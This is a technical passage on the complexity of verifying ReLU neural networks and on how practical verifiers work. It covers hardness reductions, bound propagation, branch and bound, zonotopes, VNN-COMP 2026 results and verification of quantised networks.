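Katz and colleagues' original reduction also started from 3-SAT, and fractional inputs were a problem there too. For each input, the reduction included a small subnetwork meant to accept only values within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that this subnetwork actually accepts every number between 0 and 1. They replace it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues later repaired their reduction differently.

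Sälzer and Lange then showed that verification is still hard for networks with only one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network adds up |xᵢ − ½| over all inputs and subtracts a penalty for each false clause. On the box [0,1]ⁿ, the output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause is false. The network uses 2n + m ReLU units, usually fewer than the four per clause in Soltanalian's construction.

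Froese, Grillo and Skutella describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as open before their paper. Sälzer and Lange's theorem seems to cover it already, because when the output can never exceed n/2, asking whether it equals n/2 is the same as asking whether it is at least n/2. The later paper clearly adds hardness for any threshold and any input set with nonzero volume.

For any positive rational numbers c and d, verification is NP-hard even for networks whose weights and biases all come from the set {−c, 0, d}. It is also NP-hard when every ReLU unit has only one input, provided the network may also contain units that just add up their inputs. Two ReLU units can replace each adding unit, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

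None of these theorems shows that a particular network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Such a network has up to 2^300 on-off patterns, about 2 × 10^90, but their solver could ignore many of the units during its search.

### Networks with few inputs

The constructions so far need many inputs, one for each variable or vertex. But a controller may read only a few sensor values, and some networks are easier to verify when they have few inputs.

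In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each ReLU unit switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane. A thousand units give a thousand lines, which divide the plane into at most 500,501 regions. Each region has one on-off pattern, so the regions include only a small fraction of the 2^1000 possible patterns. A verifier can list the regions and solve one linear program for each.

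With d inputs, n units create at most about n^d regions. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, the actual maximum is about 2.7 × 10^23, which is too many to check one by one. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784, and nearly all of the 2^1000 activation patterns of 1,000 units can occur.

For deeper networks, the program works layer by layer. Within each region of the first hidden layer, the weighted sums in the second layer are linear functions of the input, so they divide that region further. The program discards empty pieces and continues with the next layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the instance, where ℓ counts the hidden layers plus the output layer.

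Froese and colleagues prove that positivity, the problem of deciding whether a network's output is ever greater than 0, is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs for networks with ℓ layers. A running time of F(d) · n^c, the goal described in the first section, is therefore unlikely even for this problem.

The proof for one hidden layer starts from a version of the acquaintance problem in the first section. The people are divided into k groups, and the question is whether we can choose one person from each group so that all k know one another. The network has one input per group, and the input's value selects a person from that group by number.

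Suppose there are three groups of two people, numbered 1 and 2, 4 and 8, and 13 and 21. The pairs who know each other are 1 and 8, 1 and 13, 8 and 13, 2 and 4, and 4 and 21. The network has one input for each group, and its output is a sum of narrow spikes. Each spike rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which takes three ReLU units. Each person has a spike where their group's input equals their number. Each pair who know each other has a spike where the sum of their groups' inputs equals the sum of their numbers.

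| Input | Spikes for people | Spikes for acquaintances | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8, 13) | 3 | 3, at the sums 9, 14 and 21 | 6 |
| (2, 4, 21) | 3 | 2, at the sums 6 and 25 | 5 |

The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. The numbers 1 to 6 would not work, because a sum of 5 could come from 1 and 4 or from 2 and 3.

An output above 5 requires all six spikes to be positive. Each input is then within 1/8 of some person's number, so the sum of two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of the two people's numbers. A spike can be positive at that sum only if the two people know each other. If we subtract 5 from the output, the result is positive for some inputs exactly when three people from different groups all know one another. For k groups, we subtract k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 instead.

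The network has one input per group, however many people there are. This makes the result stronger than ordinary NP-hardness, where the number of inputs may grow with the formula. An algorithm that decides positivity in time F(d) · n^c would therefore give an algorithm for the acquaintance problem with a running time of the same form.

A network with more hidden layers can evaluate formulas with more alternations between AND and OR. The levels of the W hierarchy correspond to these alternations, so each extra layer raises the hardness by one level.

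Froese and colleagues also prove, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that for a fixed depth no algorithm can have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than d. If the algorithms announced in October 2026 are correct, the hypothesis is false and the proof no longer supports this bound. The W[ℓ−1]-hardness proof doesn't use the hypothesis.

### One input and many layers

If the number of layers is unlimited, even a network with a single input can be hard to verify. The function 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Applying it 30 times in a row takes 60 ReLU units, but the result rises and falls so often that it has 2^30 linear pieces, more than a billion.

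Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer. They store a whole assignment in the base-4 digits of that input, using 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. Numbers starting with the digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those starting with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap between these ranges leaves room for the network's output to change gradually. Binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and a ReLU network's output cannot jump.

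Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain digits the encoding does not use, so they do not encode an assignment. To exclude them, Bournez and colleagues build a subnetwork two units wide that outputs 0 only very close to the 2^n valid codes. The rest of the network reads the digits one by one and checks the clauses.

With one unit per layer, the output is monotonic in the input and has few linear pieces, so verification takes polynomial time. The complexity of verification with two or three units per layer is an open question when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1.

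| Network | Finding a violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of ReLU units | polynomial time |
| Fixed number of layers and inputs | polynomial time |
| One hidden layer and one output, any number of inputs | NP-complete |
| One input, one unit per layer | polynomial time |
| One input, two or three units per layer | open |
| One input, four units per layer | NP-complete |

A narrow network can also feed its output back into its input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that if this can repeat without limit, no algorithm can compute the worst output of every such network with four units per layer, even to within a fixed error below ¼.

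### Approximate answers

The four-unit construction also shows that estimating a network's largest output to within 5% is NP-hard. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The network's largest output is m/3 for a formula of the first kind and at most 3m/10 for one of the second. For 3,000 clauses, these values are 1,000 and 900, so an algorithm that always estimated the largest output to within 5% would distinguish the two cases.

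This also limits polynomial-time verifiers that compute an upper bound on the output. Suppose the bound from such a verifier is always less than m/30 above the true maximum. The bound would then be below m/3 for every formula with many false clauses, and at least m/3 for every satisfiable formula. Unless P = NP, every such verifier must therefore overshoot by m/30 or more on some of these networks.

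Estimating the maximum output is also hard, even to within a large factor. If we subtract (m − 1)/3 from the output, the maximum is 1/3 for a satisfiable formula and 0 or less for any other. We could then tell from an estimate within any factor, even 1,000, whether the maximum is positive and so whether the formula is satisfiable. Froese and colleagues cite a proof that approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard, and show that it is also W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs. These results depend on shifting the maximum close to 0, where a tiny absolute error can be a large relative one. Håstad's theorem gives a gap that grows with the number of clauses and needs no shift.

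### Hardness with noisy weights

All these proofs use carefully chosen weights, such as exactly 2/3 or 1/2. The weights of a trained network come from random starting values and noisy data, so one might hope that hard cases depend on coincidences that almost never occur in practice. The simplex method for linear programming is a precedent, since it can take exponential time on specially constructed problems but runs in polynomial time on average once small random noise is added to their coefficients.

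*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* tests whether adding random noise to a network's parameters makes exact verification easier. An adversary first chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1. Each weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005), comparable to the error from rounding to ten binary places. The noisy values are cut off at −2 and 2 and rounded to a fine grid so that a verifier can read them exactly. The box and the threshold stay the same.

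As mentioned in the first section, exact verification stays hard on average over this noise unless NP ⊆ BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3, and most researchers believe that it does not contain NP.

The proof compares the effect of the noise with the gap from Håstad's theorem. Let the threshold be 19m/60, halfway between 3m/10 and m/3. The largest output is at least m/60 above the threshold for a satisfiable formula and at least m/60 below it for a formula with many false clauses. Noise can change the correct verdict only if it moves the output by at least m/60 somewhere in the box.

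A change in a weight or bias of a hidden unit moves the output by at most twice that change, because the inputs are at most 1 and the noisy output weights are at most 2 in size. A change of the same size in the output layer has a smaller effect. The network has at most 14m + 4 weights and biases, and the combined effect of their changes is at most 23m times the average size of the noise. A Gaussian with standard deviation 2^−11 has an average size of about 0.0004, so on average the output moves by at most about 0.009m. This is a little over half the margin of about 0.017m.

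The noise is independent across weights, so large total deviations are very rare. The noise changes the verdict with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.0004 for m = 64 clauses.

A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for SAT. The algorithm translates the formula into one with Håstad's gap, builds the network, adds the noise and runs the verifier, stopping it if it takes more than 100 times its expected running time. This happens with probability at most 1%. Generating the noise with ordinary random bits adds at most another 1% to the probability of error, which remains far below 1/3.

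The margin between the two cases has to grow with the network. If they differed by only one false clause, the margin would stay constant as the number of noisy weights grew, and the noise would eventually exceed it. Soltanalian illustrates this with copies of the eight-clause example, measuring the noise level at which the margin still exceeded the bound on the output's movement in half the trials. That level hardly changed when every copy contained a contradiction, going from 0.00115 for one copy to 0.00113 for 128, but it fell to 0.0000085 when only one copy did.

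The theorem comes from a technical report whose sole author acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. The central identity is easy to check by hand, as shown above, but the full proof also depends on details about rounding and sampling.

Even if every detail is correct, the theorem uses noise that is small compared with the weights, and it concerns worst-case networks, not typical trained ones. Soltanalian notes that polynomial-time verification remains possible for networks with a fixed number of inputs, networks in which only a few units can switch on or off within the box, and networks whose training has left wide margins around the threshold.

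## How neural network verifiers work and how far they reach

Exact verification of a ReLU network is hard in the worst case, so verifiers try fast methods first and use slower ones only on problems the fast ones leave unresolved. A typical verifier searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes an upper bound on the output, tightens that bound, and finally splits the problem into cases.

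The triangle from the maximum cut proof will serve as the example. Its network has inputs x, y and z between 0 and 1, uses two ReLU units per term, and outputs

|x − y| + |y − z| + |x − z|

The specification is that the output never exceeds 2. This holds because the sum is always twice the difference between the largest and smallest inputs. A verifier has only the weights and must find its own proof.

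### Searching for a counterexample

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It picks a random input and computes how the output changes with each input value. It then moves each value a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If a step takes a value out of its range, PGD resets that value to the nearest limit.

Suppose the search starts at (0.6, 0.5, 0.2), where the output is 0.8. Raising x or lowering z increases the output, while a small change to y has no effect. With a step of 0.2, the search moves to (0.8, 0.5, 0) and then to (1, 0.5, 0), where the outputs are 1.6 and 2. No further step increases the output. If the specification were "at most 1.9", the last point would be a counterexample and the verifier could stop. With the threshold at 2, the search finds no counterexample, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

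A search can also get stuck. At (½, ½, ½), the output and every difference are 0. Software normally sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, so a search that starts at this point never moves. Verifiers therefore restart PGD from many random points.

### Bounding the output

The simplest way to bound the output is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every unit, layer by layer. For a layer Wx + b, the new limits are

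lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. In the example, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU unit outputs at most 1. Adding the six units gives an upper bound of 6.

This bound is valid but loose, because intervals don't record that several units depend on the same inputs. The units for x − y and y − x cannot both output 1. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows the same effect without any ReLU. If a and b lie between −1 and 1, then a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2. Adding those two intervals gives −4 to 4, although the sum is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. In a deep network, this error can grow with every layer.

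Linear bound propagation keeps formulas in the inputs instead of plain intervals. Its best-known version is CROWN. If a unit's weighted sum z can be negative or positive, CROWN encloses the unit between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. This kind of simpler over-approximation is called a relaxation. CROWN needs a relaxation only for unstable units, those that can be either on or off within the input box, because all other units are already linear there.

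CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with its upper line if the unit's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear formula in terms of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until only the inputs remain. The largest value of a linear formula over a box is easy to find. CROWN also needs the limits l and u of every unit, which it can compute by the same method, starting from that unit instead of the output.

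In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is ½(z + 1). The units for x − y and y − x together contribute at most

½(x − y + 1) + ½(y − x + 1) = 1

The inputs cancel, and the three pairs give an upper bound of 3.

### Tightening the bounds

α-CROWN improves the bound by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines. Take the output x − ReLU(x) with x between −2 and 1, whose true maximum is 0. The unit has a negative weight, so the upper bound uses its lower line and becomes x − λx. A common rule sets λ to 0 when the range extends further below zero than above it, which gives a bound of 1. In general the bound is 1 − λ, so raising λ to 1 gives the exact answer. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all units together by gradient steps. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so it can stop at any time.

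In the triangle network, all six units have positive weights, and CROWN uses only their upper lines. Those lines have no adjustable slope, so the bound stays at 3.

No other method that relaxes each unit separately does better. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so for z between −1 and 1, the smallest convex region containing the graph of ReLU is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At z = 0, this triangle allows any output from 0 to ½. All six units have z = 0 at the input (½, ½, ½), so a relaxation of single units has to allow each of them to output ½, for a total of 3, although the network's real output there is 0.

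In 2019, Salman, Yang and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier. In experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years, they computed the best bounds that single-unit relaxations allow. These bounds closed little of the gap between what attacks could break and what verifiers could prove robust.

Constraints that cover several units at once can pass the barrier. In the example,

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − z) + ReLU(z − x) ≤ 1

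because the left side always equals the largest input minus the smallest. Separate relaxations allow it to reach 1.5. The same constraint holds for the three opposite units, and adding the two constraints proves that the output is at most 2. Verifiers such as PRIMA compute joint constraints for small groups of units. The difficulty is choosing the groups, since 1,000 unstable units contain about 166 million groups of three.

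### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases and bounds each one until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. If x ≥ y, the term |x − y| equals x − y, so it needs no relaxation. The table covers the x ≥ y half of the example.

| Case | Upper bound | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ y | (x − y) + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| x ≥ y ≥ z | (x − y) + (y − z) + 1 | 2 |
| x ≥ y and z ≥ y | (x − y) + (z − y) + 1 | 3 |
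| x ≥ z ≥ y | 2(x − y) | 2 |
| z ≥ x ≥ y | 2(z − y) | 2 |

The verifier splits the two cases with a bound of 3 and closes the other three. The half with x ≤ y works the same way, so the proof has six final cases, one for each ordering of x, y and z. The six units have 64 on-off patterns, but most never occur.

The table is for a verifier whose splits each settle both units of a pair. A verifier that splits on one unit at a time has to infer the consequences for the others. If it has fixed the units for x − y and y − z as on and still relaxes the other four, its bound is ½(x − z) + 2, which can reach 2.5. To lower the bound to 2, it must infer that the units for y − x and z − y are off.

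β-CROWN does this by adding each split condition to the bound with a multiplier β. In this case x − y is never negative, so for every β ≥ 0

y − x ≤ y − x + β(x − y)

The right side has a maximum of 1 when β is 0 and ½ when β is ½. When β is 1, it equals 0, which proves that the unit for y − x is off. β-CROWN uses gradient steps to adjust the multipliers and slopes together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of cases at once because β-CROWN doesn't have to solve a linear program for each one.

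A verifier can also split the input ranges into smaller boxes. On the example, this method would prove that the output is at most 2.01, but it would run forever without proving that the output is at most 2. However small the boxes become, one of them contains the corner (1, 0, 0), where the output is exactly 2. If that box has width w, the relaxation of |y − z| adds as much as w, so the bound is 2 + w.

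The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these methods. Its developers describe an addition called Clip-and-Verify in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Clip-and-Verify discards parts of a case that the bounds have already ruled out. The developers report that it can cut the running time by more than half on networks used to prove the stability of controllers.

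### Mixed-integer programming and cutting planes

Mixed-integer programming, or MIP, is optimisation under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit whose weighted sum d lies between −1 and 1, a variable p records the state, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ d, h ≤ p, h ≤ d + 1 − p

then force h to equal ReLU(d). A general-purpose MIP solver can maximise the network's output exactly.

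In the example, let p, q and r be the states of the units for x − y, y − z and z − x. The opposite units have states 1 − p, 1 − q and 1 − r. The solver first allows fractional states, and p = q = r = ½ again permits an output of 3.

A cutting plane is an added constraint that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. To find one here, note that |d| = 2 · ReLU(d) − d and that the three differences add up to 0. The output therefore equals

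2 · (ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − z) + ReLU(z − x))

which is at most 2(p + q + r). The same calculation with the opposite units shows that it is also at most 2(3 − p − q − r). If p + q + r is 0 or 1, the first limit is at most 2, and if it is 2 or 3, the second one is. "The output is at most 2" is therefore a valid cutting plane, and it proves the specification without any branching. In larger networks, a cut usually covers a few units and only tightens the bound.

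α,β-CROWN also takes cuts from its own case splits, with a method named BICCOS. Once it has proved the case p = q = 1, for example, it can add p + q ≤ 1 to the remaining problem, because any counterexample still to be found must satisfy it. NeuralSAT, another verifier, records excluded combinations as clauses, such as (¬p ∨ ¬q), in the manner of a CDCL solver.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers push a whole set of values through the network from input to output. A zonotope describes such a set by a centre and a list of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces the use of zonotopes in verification to Girard's 2005 work on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Gehr and colleagues first applied them to neural networks in 2018.

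The unit cube becomes

x = ½ + ½e₁, y = ½ + ½e₂, z = ½ + ½e₃

so x − y is ½e₁ − ½e₂. ReLU(x − y) lies between ½(x − y) and ½(x − y) + ½, which the zonotope writes as ½(x − y) + ¼ + ¼e₄ with a new error term. When the network adds up its six units, e₁, e₂ and e₃ cancel and the output is

3/2 + ¼(e₄ + e₅ + e₆ + e₇ + e₈ + e₉)

This ranges from 0 to 3, with the same upper bound as CROWN's. Each unstable unit adds an error term, so programs occasionally remove some terms to stay fast, which makes the set looser.

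*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* addresses the weakness of single-unit relaxations. It divides the verification of a deep network into many small problems and represents the values in each with a zonotope, which preserves some of the dependencies between units.

A star set also has a centre and a list of terms, but it allows any linear constraints on the terms, so it can represent "the part of the cube where x ≥ y" exactly. At each unstable unit, an exact analysis splits the star in two, one part for each state of the unit. For the triangle network, the analysis ends with six stars, one per ordering. Every split adds a constraint, and checking whether a star is empty requires solving a linear program, so the method becomes slow when many units are unstable.

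### Choosing a method

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes each team's description of its tool. Most tools combine several methods, and the table shows where each method is most useful.

| Method | Bound on the example | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 6 | Rough estimates, and training |
| Zonotopes | 3 | Fast checks of many cases, and controllers that run in a loop with a physical system |
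| CROWN and α-CROWN | 3 | Large networks, and each case in branch and bound |
| Branching on units | 2, with six cases | Networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers |
| Branching on inputs | Just above 2 | Networks with few inputs |
| MIP with cuts | 2 | Small networks |
| Exact star sets | 2, with six sets | Small networks, or when the user wants every counterexample |

Branching on inputs can work on very large networks when there are few inputs to split. The largest network in one of the competition's synthetic families has about 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

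### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training makes a network easier to verify. Besides lowering the error on each example, as ordinary training does, it computes bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs near that example and lowers the worst error those bounds allow.

Interval bounds are popular for this purpose because they take little compute and training can follow their gradient. Training steers the network away from structures on which intervals are loose. For example, a network can compute 2a directly or as (a + b) + (a − b). If the intervals for a and b are equally wide, the second form gives an interval twice as wide as the first, so training favours the first. Weights also tend to shrink, and fewer units stay unstable.

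Such training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. One method, MTL-IBP, reduces this loss by training on a mixture of the error from interval bounds and the error on inputs found by an attack. Kaulen used it to train six image classifiers for the 2026 competition. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness questions per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. In each question, every pixel value may change by up to the stated amount on a scale from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

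| Images, largest change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

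Of the 60,000 questions, 2,994 (5%) timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, those runs took almost 35 days of computing time and gave no answer.

The timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, the wide network seems less robust than the standard one, but if every image that timed out were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network.

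### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Related instances form a benchmark, and the organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. They run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost.

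Participants vote on which benchmarks belong to the regular track. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the top four of the 13 tools and a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple, which came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Counterexamples | Proofs | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
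| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. In 2026 it settled 94% of the regular instances, but this is not the chance that it would settle a question about some new network. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. People who propose benchmarks also adjust the difficulty. For several image benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed instances that plain CROWN could prove.

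SuperSimple runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never branches. It solved 1,551 instances, about half as many as the winner, and found 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. Finding violations was therefore mostly easy on these benchmarks, and the more elaborate methods mattered for proofs. Part of the gap is due to SuperSimple running without a GPU and having results for only 17 benchmarks.

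Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MIP and branch and bound on a GPU. It solved 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN but beat tools that research groups had developed for years. Wehbe and Bak describe only its branch-and-bound solver as possibly new, so the result mainly shows how quickly an agent can turn published methods into a competitive program.

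The benchmark SAT ReLU uses the hardness construction to test verifiers. Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables and translated each into a network with one hidden layer. One output reaches 1 when the formula is true, and another rises above 0 when any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample to the specification is a satisfying assignment. The benchmark can expose faulty verifiers because Manino knows the correct answer to every instance in advance, which is rare in this field. Each instance has a time limit of about 100 seconds. A SAT solver solves random formulas of this size in well under a second, but a network verifier receives only the weights and has to work with the relaxations described above.

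### What makes an instance hard

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is among the competition's largest networks. Its 18 specifications cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million units in the first layer. The effect spreads in later layers, but if the change is small, most units stay in the same state and need no relaxation.

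ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, shows how much unstable units matter. It rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more of them, which makes the same specification harder to prove. For example, if z lies between 1 and 3, the unit ReLU(z) is always on and simply outputs z. The expression

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

also equals z, but both of its units are unstable.

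Vision transformers, another regular-track benchmark, are hard to verify at a much smaller size. The benchmark's two networks have about 70,000 parameters each and classify roughly 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each of the 3,072 input values may change by up to 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team chose 200 instances for which PGD found no counterexample in 1,000 restarts and a CROWN-like method did not easily find a proof.

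Part of the difficulty comes from attention, the operation that sets how strongly each part of a transformer's input influences the others. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose a and b lie between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), so any linear upper bound must be at least 1 halfway between them, at (0, 0), where the product is 0. Fixing ReLU units doesn't remove this gap, so the verifier has to split the ranges of a and b as well. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose adjustable linear bounds for these products, similar to the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN.

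Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how much memory one of the two transformers needs. Its weights fill 0.3 megabytes, but ten rounds of branch and bound, with only 78 cases, used about 1,020 megabytes.

### Larger networks

A single GPU's memory limits the size of network it can handle, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models on several GPUs and tested both on two GPUs.

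With tensor parallelism, each GPU stores part of every weight matrix and does part of the calculation. This cut memory use from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU in a test that bounded the output of a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, where each input could change by up to 0.01. In deeper networks, the program avoids extra communication between GPUs by using interval bounds for some of the hidden units. On classifiers of handwritten digits, with input changes of up to 0.02, this changed the final bounds by less than 6 for a four-layer network but by up to 792 for a six-layer one. The bounds remained valid but were too loose to be useful.

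With fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores half of the weights and briefly assembles the full matrix for the layer it is processing. This produces the same bounds as a single GPU. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks when the verifier used only CROWN.

Splitting the weights between GPUs stopped saving memory once the verifier also had to branch. For a digit classifier with input changes of up to 0.05, the weights take about 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes take about 1.5 gigabytes because the verifier keeps a separate set for each case. On a larger CIFAR-100 classifier, the two-GPU version proved a specification, but α-CROWN completed the proof without branching, and each GPU used slightly more memory than a single one would have. To extend complete verification to larger networks, developers will need to distribute the slopes too.

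Researchers have also begun to apply these methods to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The property to verify is that the model's highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word) keeps a higher score than the other 50,256. It must hold for every point within a distance ε of one text's embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts the text. The experiment covers 50 samples for each value of ε.

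Such a result covers small numerical disturbances to one text but not rewordings, because changing even one word usually moves the embedding much further. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise computes zonotope bounds for GPT-2 and other open language models, using the verifier CORA. Members of the NeuralSAT team have started developing ZonoGPT, a representation designed for larger models of this type.

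## Other kinds of network and other properties

The last two sections covered ReLU networks that compute with exact numbers, and mostly the problem of deciding whether some input in a box pushes the output past a threshold. Changing the kind of network or the property being checked can put the problem in another complexity class.

### Smooth activations

For any piecewise linear activation, a checker can guess which piece each unit uses and solve a linear program, so finding a violation is still in NP. This covers step functions and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with 0.

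The argument fails for curved activations. A network of squaring units can multiply, because

xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²)

Such a network can evaluate any system of polynomial equations, so finding a violation is ∃ℝ-complete. For the system x + y = 3, xy = 1 from the first section, the only inputs that meet the output condition are irrational. Wurm cites earlier proofs that the problem is also ∃ℝ-hard for the usual S-shaped activations.

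The sigmoid activation, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), contains the exponential function, and it is not clear whether an exact verification algorithm exists for networks that use it. Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) that, for a particular set of smooth activations, the existence of such an algorithm is equivalent to an open question of Alfred Tarski's about real arithmetic with exponentials. In practice, verifiers bound the curve with straight lines and split the input range, as in the last section.

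### Finite-width arithmetic

Real hardware stores each number in a limited number of bits. In fixed-point arithmetic with f bits after the binary point, every number is a multiple of 1/2^f, and the hardware rounds after each operation. Converting a network to such a format is called quantisation.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proved that verifying quantised neural networks is PSPACE-hard. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that this result depends on how the problem is stated, though many readers took it to mean that quantisation itself makes verification harder. The result requires a specification in bit-vector logic, which can refer to single bits of a number ("the last bit of the output is 0"). It also requires the bit width to be part of the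 instance, written as an ordinary number, so that seven digits are enough to specify a width of a million bits.

| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with the weights already stored in it | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, width given as a number | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, only the precision varies | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
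| Floating-point, exponent width varies too | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose yes answers have evidence of exponential length that a program can check in exponential time.

The result in the first row holds because a counterexample has a known, modest number of bits, and a checker can run the network on it.

A very wide number, however, can store the whole history of a register. The 3-bit full counter from the section on circuits with memory runs through eight states. With the first tick in the rightmost place, the history of its register s₀ is 10101010. The network can double this number, which shifts its bits one place to the left and, ignoring the overflow, gives 01010100. Negating every bit then gives 10101011, which matches the original except in the last place, which holds the initial state. A single bitwise equation can therefore check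 the rule "s₀ becomes ¬s₀" at every tick. The same short specification covers a complete cycle of a 20-bit counter if the numbers are 1,048,576 bits wide. The network and its specification can describe runs of any circuit with memory in this way.

To prove the upper bound, Alsmann and colleagues read all the numbers one bit position at a time, storing only carries, rounding information and the guessed on-off states. Floating-point hardware must line up two numbers with different exponents before adding them, so if the exponents can be large, the program must store exponentially many bits. It is not known whether the last entry of the table can be lowered to PSPACE.

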